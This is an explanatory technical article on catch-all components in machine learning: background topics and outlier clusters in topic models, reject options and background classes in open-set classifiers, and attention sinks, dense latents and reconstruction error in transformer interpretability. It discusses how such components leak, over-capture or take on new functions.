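# Catch-all components in machine-learning models: what they absorb and whether they hide safety-relevant computation

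## What a catch-all component is and how it can fail

A catch-all component is a part of a machine-learning model, or of a tool for analysing models, that handles whatever the other parts do not. For example, a program that sorts the words of a newspaper archive into topics can keep an extra list for words that don't fit any topic. An object detector has an output that means "no object of interest here". Language models contain several such parts, some of which developed during training without anyone designing them.

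Researchers build a background word list because they are interested in the topics, not because they want to read the list. Most catch-all components are treated the same way, and this usually does no harm. It can become a problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives safety as a reason for such work, because taking models apart might explain their current safety problems and perhaps reveal those of more powerful models in advance. But this kind of analysis describes the parts that researchers can name, so it could miss anything in the remainder that matters for safety.

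### Rules that leave nothing out

With most catch-all components, the data equal the named parts plus a remainder, and some rule requires all of the input to go into either the named parts or the remainder.

Topic models show this most plainly. Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, gave each word in a document three possible origins: the general topics, a list of words peculiar to that document, or a background list for the whole collection. The probability of word *w* in document *d* is then

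$$p(w\mid d)=\lambda_{\text{topic}}\,p_{\text{topic}}(w\mid d)+\lambda_{\text{special}}\,p_{\text{special}}(w\mid d)+\lambda_{\text{back}}\,p_{\text{back}}(w)$$

where the three λs vary from document to document but always sum to one. A word that no topic explains well has to come from one of the other two lists.

Classifiers work under a similar rule. The last layer computes a score, or logit, $\ell_c$ for every class *c*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

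$$S_c=\frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\ell_{c'}}}$$

Softmax probabilities also sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits (adding five to every logit leaves them unchanged), so weak evidence for every class and strong evidence for every class can produce the same probabilities. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that a softmax over the known classes cannot return "none of the known classes". If a network that knows only the ten digits is shown a letter, it will divide all the probability among the digits. Designers of object detectors therefore add a background class, an extra output class whose training examples belong to none of the named classes.

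### Transformers

The transformer, the design behind current language models and many image models, uses the same softmax. It cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, for images, small square patches. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

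Two sorts of layer take turns. An attention layer contains several attention heads, and each head moves information from one token position to another. From the stream $x_i$ at position *i* the head computes a query $q_i=W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i=W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i=W_V x_i$. It compares the query at position *i* with the keys at all the positions it can see, and a softmax over the results gives the attention weights:

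$$A_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The head then adds up the values $v_j$ in these proportions, multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. The weights for each query sum to one, even when no position holds anything useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely discussed explanation in which the surplus weight collects on attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little content.

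The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have therefore written to the stream as it has dimensions.

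Networks are usually thought to represent features as directions in activation space, and to fit in more directions than there are dimensions by letting them overlap a little. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the idea, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is so loose that almost nothing could refute it. Much interpretability research takes linear features as a working assumption, and a tool designed to find only directions may well leave anything with another shape in the remainder.

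### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known tool of this sort is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector *x* is the activation under study, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of *f* is a latent, with one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as its dictionary direction. The latents far outnumber the dimensions of *x*: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million of them on GPT-4. In the basic version, training minimises

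$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

that is, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with the latents' activations. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest latents for each input, which fixes the sparsity directly.

The demands for an accurate reconstruction and for few directions conflict. A reconstruction from a few dozen directions will seldom match *x* exactly, and the difference, $e=x-\hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. Neither demand requires the directions to be meaningful. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept an analyst is looking for.

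### Designed, emergent and arithmetical remainders

Designers built some catch-all components deliberately, including the background topic and the background class. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab et al., 2023) added another kind, the register, to image models. A register is an extra token that matches no part of the input and gives the model somewhere to store information. The model discards it at the output. Some language models replace the MLP layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) set aside certain experts to process every token regardless of the router, so that common knowledge would gather in these shared experts and the others could specialise. "Catch-all" fits a shared expert a little loosely, since it should take what all tokens need rather than what the other experts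 leave over. The same is partly true of the background topic, whose list consists of common words.

Unlike designed components, attention sinks and dense latents emerged in training, without anyone specifying what they should hold. Dense latents are SAE latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, although the training pushes towards rare firing. Researchers noticed and named both afterwards. The distinction between emergent and designed components is not fixed, though. Darcet and colleagues introduced registers because they had found that image models were already using patches of plain background for storage.

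The reconstruction error is what remains after subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the activation. It is not a part of the language model itself, and a second SAE for the same model would leave a different error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call what the SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter" and show that much of it can be predicted from the activation, so it is not just noise.

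Only the designed components have an intended purpose that we can check them against. Attention sinks were not designed, so one that turns out to do something useful has not malfunctioned, despite its name.

### Ablation, patching and probes

To find out what a component holds, researchers either interfere with it or read it.

Ablation means removing a component, or fixing it at zero or at its average, to see what changes. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that setting a component to zero often gives noisy results, because it may disrupt the model in a way that never happens in normal operation. This problem is probably worse for components that are active on nearly every input, as several catch-all components are.

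Patching means replacing a component's value on one input with its value on another. Cirillo and colleagues patched a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They saved the first MLP layer's output on a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then substituted it for that layer's output while the model processed a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the second or third MLP layer had the same result, which places the causally important step early in the network.

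Neither method settles everything. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe errors in both directions. If the model has two routes to the same answer, ablating one changes nothing, although the model was using it. And a patch can change the answer through a route that lay idle until the patch activated it. For edits to SAE latents there is a further trap. Suppose an analyst changes the latents from *f* to *f′*. The clean way to do it is

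$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}(f'-f)$$

which carries the reconstruction error along untouched. If the analyst instead feeds the model the SAE's edited reconstruction, the error disappears at the same moment, and the measured effect mixes the edit with the loss of the remainder. Circuit diagrams, which chart how components influence one another, can keep the error as an unlabelled "error node". That is sound practice. It also means that part of the model's behaviour may run through a box with no description.

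A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations without interfering with the model. Darcet and colleagues used probes on repurposed background patches in image models, which they identified by their unusually large output vectors. A probe for a patch's position in the image was right 41.7% of the time on normal patches and 22.8% on the unusual ones. A probe for the type of aircraft, reading a single patch, was right 17.1% of the time on normal patches and 79.1% on the unusual ones. The unusual patches had lost information about their own position and gained information about the whole image.

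A probe that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether each square was "black or white" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours", meaning the player about to move or the opponent, reached 99%. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

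### Four ways to fail

*Leakage* occurs when content meant for the catch-all ends up in the other components. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as the background class, and then tested it on Devanagari characters. The network assigned most of them to the background class, but it labeled many as digits and gave those labels high probability.

*Over-capture* is the reverse, where the catch-all absorbs content meant for the other components. The topic model of Chemudugunta and colleagues is more likely to assign a word to the background whenever the evidence for a topic is weak. On a collection of Associated Press articles, the ten most probable background words included the stems of "president", "policy" and "government", which a reader might have expected in a politics topic instead.

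Fixing one of these failures can cause the other. Dhamija and colleagues also tried a digit network without a background class, which can only reject inputs whose top probability falls below a threshold. A threshold high enough to reject most of the foreign characters would also have rejected most of the digits. Identifying either failure requires a decision about what belongs where, so the two categories apply most clearly to designed components. They can be extended to the reconstruction error if it is expected to contain only noise. A feature of the model that ends up there would then be a case of over-capture.

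A catch-all component can also acquire a new function. The standard example is the background patches in image models, which carried almost no information about the scene and which the models used to store information about the whole image. How general this is remains less certain. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on a wider range of models and confirmed several of the original claims, but found that others do not hold for every model.

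Finally, analysts may *ignore a component because of its label*. Dense latents looked like a defect of SAE training, and some researchers added training penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some dense latents track a token's position in the text and others help regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. But they accounted for fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

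## Background topics in topic models

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. The standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from a 2003 paper by David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan. It ignores word order and treats every document as the output of a simple random process. The model has a fixed number *K* of topics, and each topic is a list that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. For each document the process draws a set of topic proportions, perhaps 70% politics and 30% sport, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over proportions that sum to one. For each word it then picks a topic according to those proportions, and a word according to that topic's list. The probability of word *w* in document *d* is therefore

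$$p(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic *k* in the document and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of the word in that topic. Fitting the model means working backwards from the documents to lists and proportions that could plausibly have produced them. The topics come out without names, so analysts name them after reading the ten or so most probable words in each.

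LDA has no catch-all component, so its topics must also generate stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Analysts usually delete these words beforehand using a standard list, but several later models include a component for them instead.

### A background list for the whole collection

In 2006, Chemudugunta and colleagues published the "special words with background" model, which adds document-specific and background word lists to LDA. The model computes a word's probability as a weighted sum of three terms, one from LDA's topic formula and one from each list. A hidden switch assigns each occurrence of a word to one of these three sources.

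Suppose a document has a single topic and no special words. The background has a weight of 0.6 and gives the word "vote" a probability of 0.02. The topic has a weight of 0.4 and gives "vote" a probability of 0.03. Multiplying weight by probability gives 0.012 for each, so the model assigns half of the occurrences of "vote" to the background, although the word is more typical of the topic.

The background in the published experiments was much smaller. It accounted for 6% of the words in Associated Press articles, compared with 11% for the document-specific lists and 83% for the topics. With weights of 0.06 for the background and 0.83 for the topics, and the same two word probabilities, the background would get less than 5% of the occurrences of "vote". This kind of over-capture depends heavily on the background's weight, which the model estimates for each document.

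The fitting procedure, Gibbs sampling, also reinforces its own assignments. It passes over the collection hundreds of times and randomly reassigns each word occurrence to a topic, with probabilities proportional to products like those above. It estimates both factors from the current assignments, so once many occurrences of a word are assigned to the background, the next occurrence is more likely to be assigned there too.

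Across four collections, the background topic's share of words ranged from 5% in US patents to 11% in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices. None of the published word lists contains "the" or "of", so standard stop words were presumably removed before fitting. In papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, the background topic included "set", "results", "problem" and "function". In the Federal Register, its two most probable entries were "tagnum" and "itag", which look like leftover formatting codes.

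It is unclear whether the background helped much. Chemudugunta and colleagues also built a version without it, keeping only the topics and the document-specific lists. Both versions usually beat LDA in tests of document search, and the differences between the two were not statistically significant. The document-specific lists probably account for most of the improvement over LDA.

### Stop words in ordinary topics

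If stop words stay in the text and the model has no component to absorb them, they end up in the topics. Dieng, Ruiz and Blei measured this in *Topic Modeling in Embedding Spaces* (2019) by comparing LDA with their own embedded topic model. They trained both with 300 topics on *New York Times* articles, keeping every stop word.

The embedded topic model starts from word embeddings, vectors that place words used in similar contexts close together. Each topic is also a vector in this space. The model takes the inner product of the topic's vector with every word's vector, and a softmax turns the results into the topic's word probabilities. In the version tested, the embeddings had been fitted beforehand. Stop words occupy their own area of the space, so a topic there can collect them.

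Dieng and colleagues report that LDA had stop words in almost every topic, while their embedded model confined them to a few "stop topics". They scored each model on coherence, which is high when a topic's top words tend to appear in the same documents, and on diversity, the share of distinct words among the top 25 words of all topics. Coherence was 0.13 for LDA and 0.18 for the embedded model, and diversity was 0.14 and 0.22. The product of the two, their measure of topic quality, more than doubled, from 0.0173 to 0.0405. Diversity was still low. The top-25 lists for 300 topics have 7,500 places, which the embedded model filled with only about 1,650 different words and LDA with about 1,050.

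Diversity matters here because coherence alone can miss the problem. *Prior matters* (2017) reports that common coherence measures give higher scores to topics in which stop words have high probability. An analyst who used coherence to choose between models could therefore choose the one that leaks more stop words into its topics.

### A background that nobody designated

Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, in *Rethinking LDA* (2009), got a similar separation without adding any component. They changed the prior, which is what the model assumes about a document's topic proportions before seeing its words. Given the words assigned so far, the probability that the next word in document *d* comes from topic *t* is

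$$\frac{N_{t\mid d}+\alpha m_t}{N_d+\alpha}$$

where $N_{t\mid d}$ counts the document's words already assigned to topic *t*, $N_d$ counts all its assigned words, and α sets the strength of the prior. The usual symmetric prior gives every topic the same $m_t$. An asymmetric prior lets the model learn a different $m_t$ for each topic. A topic with a large $m_t$ is then likely in every document, including those where it has not yet appeared, and that is how "the" and "of" behave.

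Wallach and colleagues fitted both versions to 1,016 abstracts of patents on carbon nanotechnology, with the stop words left in. Under the symmetric prior, all 50 topics had a prior weight $\alpha m_t$ of 0.080, and their word lists mixed stop words with technical terms. One list began "a field emission an electron the". Under the asymmetric prior, the most heavily used topic had a weight of 0.895, and its list began "the a of to and is in". The list for another topic, with a weight of 0.187, began "carbon nanotubes nanotube catalyst". The main benefit of the asymmetric prior was that the topics were easier to interpret. It also improved predictions of unseen documents, but only by about 5% in probability per word.

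Only the prior on topic proportions has this effect. When Wallach and colleagues instead made the prior on the topics' word lists asymmetric, stop words still appeared across the topics, because such a prior favors the collection's common words in every topic.

The heavily used topic works as a catch-all, but nothing in the model marks it as one, so an analyst has to recognise it from its words. A model may also have several catch-all topics. In the patent experiment, the word list for another topic began "sub is c or and n sup", where "sub" and "sup" are probably left over from subscript and superscript codes.

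A single background topic may be too few. In *Unveiling the semantic structure of text documents using paragraph-aware Topic Models*, Roca-Sotelo and Arenas-García (2018) fitted a model with separate general and specific topics to 3,000 US patents. They kept 15 specific topics and varied the number of general ones from one to ten. With one or two general topics, coherence was worse than in LDA. As they added more, the specific topics became more coherent than LDA's. The result depends on one coherence measure, which they chose because several others behaved oddly on technical vocabulary.

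### Common words that carry meaning

Every method that collects common words risks absorbing useful ones. *Factorized Topic Models* (Zhang, Ek and colleagues, 2013) gives "learning" and "performance" as words that carry little information in a collection of machine-learning papers, which is reasonable if the aim is to tell those papers apart. But "learning" would be one of the better clues to a paper's subject in an archive that also included biology and law papers. A background topic fitted only to the machine-learning papers would still tend to absorb it.

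The model of Zhang and colleagues is explicitly designed to separate topics specific to a class from topics shared by all classes. It needs documents with class labels, and for each topic it computes a number *H* that is 0 if the topic occurs in only one class and 1 if it occurs equally in all of them. The prior multiplies the probability of a solution by $H^2-H+1$ for each topic. This factor is 1 at both extremes and falls to 0.75 halfway between them, so the prior favours topics near either extreme. The shared topics count as "structured noise", though they are noise only with respect to the labels. Zhang and colleagues also note that ordinary stop words sometimes help to identify a class, so removing a standard list of them can discard information too.

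Wallach and colleagues are more reluctant to remove frequent words. They object to deleting "model", "data" and "results", which are very common in machine-learning papers, because these words play meaningful roles. A more recent experiment shows how hard such words are to classify. In *Visual Exploration of Stopword Probabilities in Topic Models*, Xue, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate stop words from topic words by how they were spread across the 30 topics of an LDA model of university publications. Their examples of topic words were the two most relevant words of each topic, which included "this", normally a stop word. The trained classifier listed "this" as a likely stop word, along with "data", "model", "study" and "use", which had also been examples of topic words. Xue and colleagues add that users often disagree about whether a word is a stop word, and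 they let the user set the threshold.

### A background fixed by hand

An analyst who already knows which words are uninformative can write the background list directly. Dawson and Kendziorski (2012), in *Survival-Supervised Latent Dirichlet Allocation Models for Genomic Analysis of Time-to-Event Outcomes*, did so with data on 448 women with ovarian cancer. They represented each patient as a "document" whose words stood for the drugs she had received and for genes with extreme measurements. All the patients had received a platinum drug and a taxane, so Dawson and Kendziorski fixed one of seven topics to consist almost entirely of "platinum" and "taxane".

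Their model links the topics to survival through the hazard, the risk of dying at time *t* for a patient who is still alive:

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{k}b_k\,\bar z_k\Big)$$

Here $\bar z_k$ is the share of the patient's words that come from topic *k*, and $b_k$ is that topic's effect. The background topic's effect is fixed at zero, so the effects of the other six topics are measured relative to it.

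Fixing the background topic's coefficient at zero does not by itself restrict the model's predictions, but it does restrict how an analyst can read the coefficients. The topic shares sum to one, so adding 1 to every coefficient and dividing the baseline hazard $h_0$ by *e* leaves every patient's hazard unchanged. Suppose that a larger share of background words went with better survival, with a coefficient of −1, and that the six gene topics had no effect. The fitted model would give the background 0 and each gene topic +1, so it would look as if all six genetic patterns were harmful and treatment made no difference.

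The background share could in principle carry such an effect, because it varied between patients. Each patient's document received one word per drug, so a woman who had two platinum drugs had "platinum" twice. If the number of drugs affected survival, or reflected how ill the patient was, that difference would fall partly into the background topic, which was assumed to have no effect of its own. Any distortion in this study was probably small, since the documents averaged 347 words and no patient had more than a minimal share of the background. The assumption would be riskier with a larger background.

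### Documents that fit no cluster

Many newer topic models sort whole documents instead of words. BERTopic, a widely used package, uses a language model to turn each document into a vector, compresses the vectors to a few dimensions, and finds dense groups with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. Each group becomes a topic. HDBSCAN compares the density around each document with the density around its neighbours (Zve, Icard and colleagues, 2025, *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*). It labels documents in sparse regions −1 and assigns them to no topic. Analysts often leave these documents out as noise.

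The members of this outlier cluster, unlike those of a background topic, need not have anything in common. The cluster can also be far larger. In a discussion among BERTopic users, *Best practice regarding outliers for dynamic topic modeling*, one analyst reported that 2,694 of 5,564 scientific abstracts (48%) were labelled outliers. Changing the settings may not help much. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) lists four combinations of settings for one collection, and the number of sentences labelled −1 ranged only from 6,829 to 7,353. BERTopic can also force the outliers into the nearest topics, but the analyst with the abstracts suspected that this had blurred the topics, which would mean replacing over-capture with leakage.

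Some of these documents are outliers only because they appear before others on the same topic. Zve and colleagues took 102 French news articles about a plan by the energy company TotalEnergies to build a research centre on the campus of the École Polytechnique, a leading engineering school. They clustered the articles repeatedly with each of nine embedding models, adding newer articles each time. On average, 80% of the articles that were outliers at some point later joined a topic. Some of this is expected, because adding articles on the same dispute fills in the sparse regions. Still, a document that fits a topic a few months later is hard to dismiss as noise.

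*From Noise to Signal* (Zve, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, covers 1,616 French articles on hydrogen energy over 81 days, clustered afresh each day. It distinguishes anticipatory outliers, which appeared before the topic they eventually joined, from outliers that drifted into a topic that already existed when they appeared. Eleven embedding models agreed on only a small set of anticipatory outliers, so whether an article looks like an early signal depends a good deal on the embedding model.

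Articles that never joined a topic may be more worrying than those that joined one late. In the TotalEnergies collection, outliers that later joined a topic used words such as "lobbying", "cabinet" and "Saclay" (the site of the campus) more often, and Zve and colleagues associate these words with institutional support for the project. Outliers that never joined used "Greenpeace", "militant" and "recours" (a legal challenge) more often. The collection is small, but an analyst who discarded the remaining outliers would probably have lost more of the opponents' case than of the supporters'.

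## Reject classes and background classes in classifiers

A classifier with a fixed list of classes will eventually receive an input that belongs to none of them. Designers can have it reject any input whose best label scores below a threshold, or they can add a background class, which serves much the same purpose as a background topic in a topic model. A topic model fills its background topic from the collection, but someone has to choose the examples for a background class, and that choice matters a lot.

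### Chow's rule

Chi-Keung Chow derived the best threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the version given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and a rejection costs *c*, which is less than 0.5. If the most probable class has probability *p*, answering costs $1-p$ on average. The classifier should therefore reject whenever

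$$\max_y p(y\mid x)\le 1-c$$

With a rejection penalty of 0.2, the classifier answers only if its top probability is above 0.8. It answers whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct and every input belongs to a known class. Deep networks often get the probabilities wrong, but the second condition causes more trouble here. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs, such as a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, which gets two middling probabilities and falls below the threshold. A novel input may stay above the threshold. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that draws a boundary between bicycles and airplanes. Its confidence grows with distance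 from the boundary, so it will very confidently label an unfamiliar object "airplane" if the object falls far out on the airplane side.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that better probabilities would not solve this. Suppose a classifier knows cats and dogs but has never seen a fox, and a blurry photograph has a 90% chance of showing a fox, 9% a dog and 1% a cat. A classifier that has learned its two classes perfectly will report "dog" with 90% probability, because a dog is nine times as likely as a cat, and this passes a threshold of 0.8. If cat and dog are equally likely, it will report 50% for each, whether the chance of a fox is 1% or 99%.

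Narasimhan and colleagues also derive the best rule for rejecting ambiguous and novel inputs together. In simplified notation, it rejects *x* when

$$a\,\bigl(1-\max_y p(y\mid x)\bigr)+b\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ measure how likely the input is among known and among novel inputs, and the constants depend on the costs and on how common novel inputs are. Setting *b* to zero leaves a form of Chow's rule. The *b* term requires some assumption about what novel inputs look like, which comes from the training examples when a background class is used.

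### What the extra class learns

The background class has a simple ancestor, which Dhamija and colleagues trace to work by Ofer Matan and others in 1990. It adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax:

$$S_c=\frac{e^{\ell_c}}{e^{\alpha}+\sum_{c'}e^{\ell_{c'}}}$$

Suppose there are two classes and both logits are −3, which is weak evidence for either. An ordinary softmax gives each class a probability of 0.5. Adding a "none of the above" option with a fixed logit α of zero gives each class about 0.05 and "none of the above" the remaining 0.9. A background class replaces the fixed α with a logit that the network computes from the input.

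The network learns to compute the background logit from a limited set of examples. Training raises the logit on these examples and lowers it on the known classes, but does not directly constrain it for other inputs. A network that learns to separate digits from Latin letters might rely on strokes that letters have and digits lack. It could then mistake a character from another script for a digit because the character also lacks those strokes. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) states the underlying assumption that the background examples must be sufficiently representative of the unknown classes. No collection of examples can guarantee this, because there is no limit to the possible unknown classes. Dhamija and colleagues note that the assumption holds by construction on standard detection benchmarks, so good results there may be weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

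Some background examples are much more useful than others. When Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier with handwritten letters as the background, it also became robust to photographs of animals and vehicles, but training with the photographs instead did not make it robust to letters. Photographs look nothing like digits, so a network can learn to exclude them without learning much about the boundaries of the digit classes.

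### The entropic and Objectosphere losses

Dhamija and colleagues divide inputs into known classes, background classes that supply training examples, and never-seen classes that appear only in testing. They object that a separate background class forces the network to gather all unknown inputs into one region of its feature space, even those that closely resemble a known class. They instead add no extra output and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for background examples, so that a threshold can reject the input.

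For an example of a known class *c*, the entropic open-set loss is the usual $-\log S_c(x)$. For a background example it is

$$J_E(x)=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log S_c(x)$$

where *C* is the number of known classes. The loss is lowest when every class has probability $1/C$. With ten classes, the uniform output has a loss of 2.30. An output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 4.15, because the logarithm penalises the nine very small probabilities heavily.

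The Objectosphere loss adds a term for the length of the feature vector $F(x)$, the internal representation from which the last layer computes the logits:

$$J_R=J_E+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\lVert F(x)\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for known classes}\\ \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{for background examples}\end{cases}$$

The Objectosphere loss pushes the feature vectors of background examples towards length zero and penalises known examples whose feature vectors are shorter than a threshold ξ. If the last layer has no bias terms, a zero vector makes every logit zero and the output exactly uniform. Ordinary networks already tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar inputs, and the loss widens this difference. In an ordinary digit classifier, the average feature length was 95 for digits and 32 for kinds of input never seen in training. With the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 77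 and 2.

Dhamija and colleagues tested the losses on digits, again with letters as the background, and on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For the photographs, they used half of the broad categories in the related CIFAR-100 collection as background and the other half as never-seen inputs. The table gives the percentage of test images from the known classes that each network accepted and labelled correctly, at a threshold where it accepted 1% of the never-seen inputs as known.

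| Known classes | Never-seen inputs | Threshold only | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Digits | Printed letters (NotMNIST) | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Digits | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Photographs | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
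| Photographs | House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

The gains on Devanagari are large, and larger at a stricter threshold. When the threshold let through only one in a thousand characters absent from training, the background class scored 44% and the Objectosphere loss 91%. But the digit network had only two feature dimensions, which made its behaviour easy to plot and probably made it unusually hard to fit a background region between ten digit classes. The new losses had much less of an advantage in the photograph network, which had 1,024 dimensions. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than a network trained without background examples.

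Multiplying the softmax score by the feature length before thresholding raised the Objectosphere result to 43.3% on CIFAR-100 and 54.5% on house numbers. Feature length was therefore useful on the photographs, but the best method still rejected or mislabelled more than half of the known images in the CIFAR-100 test.

### The same losses on ImageNet

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on three divisions of ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs than the digit datasets or CIFAR. In one division, some breeds of hunting dog were known classes and others were background. The entropic loss improved almost all the scoring rules it was combined with. Most methods worked well on new images from the background classes, but tended to do poorly on images from classes that were absent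 from training. One would expect this if the networks had mainly learned to recognise the particular background classes they trained on.

Bisgin and colleagues' comparison of a background class with the entropic loss was not quite even. They gave the background class less weight in training because it had more examples than any single known class, but weighted all examples equally under the entropic loss.

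More recently, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain background class consistently outperformed the other training methods it compared, on both small and large datasets. Those methods included the Objectosphere loss and outlier exposure. Going by the formula in *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), outlier exposure has the same term for background examples as the entropic loss, but with an adjustable weight. Manuel Günther co-wrote both the 2018 paper that proposed the Objectosphere loss and the 2026 paper that advises against it when the background resembles the known classes.

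If a background breed looks like a known breed, a loss that shortens the background breed's feature vectors will also shorten the known breed's, a problem Van den Bergh and colleagues call magnitude collapse. The network then has trouble recognising the known breed and is more likely to reject it. This over-capture affects only known classes that resemble something in the background. No later scoring rule can repair it, because the information that separated the two breeds is gone. On large datasets, networks trained with these losses could do worse than networks trained with no background examples.

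This is in some tension with the earlier finding that the most useful background examples resemble the known classes, but both can be true. Letters are similar enough to digits that a network can learn from them where the digit classes end, but two breeds of hunting dog may share most of the features the network needs. A separate background output lets the network keep long feature vectors for both breeds and point them in different directions.

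Van den Bergh and colleagues got their best results by combining a background class with a threshold that takes feature length into account. In such a system, the background output may be useful mainly during training. Bisgin and colleagues point out that its value adds no new information at test time, since a high background probability already lowers the probabilities of the known classes.

### A strong ordinary classifier

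A sceptic could argue that much of this machinery is unnecessary. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier good at telling its known classes apart will usually be good at rejecting unknown ones too. They measured rejection by AUROC, the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50%. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

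They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied image distortions and other standard techniques. They also scored inputs by the top logit instead of the top softmax probability, because the softmax discards most of the information about feature length that the logits keep. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, these changes raised AUROC to 83.0%, from the 57.7% that earlier papers had reported for the baseline. The leading specialised method had achieved 78.2%, and the same training improvements raised it to 82.5%. Averaged over six benchmarks, the two improved methods differed by 0.03 percentage points.

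This suggests that many earlier papers had compared a carefully tuned method with a neglected baseline. Some papers still do. *Exploring Diverse Representations for Open Set Recognition* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reports 80.0% for its own method on TinyImageNet and 57.7% for the softmax baseline. These figures may not be strictly comparable with the 83.0%, but the old baseline makes the new method look much better than a strong baseline would.

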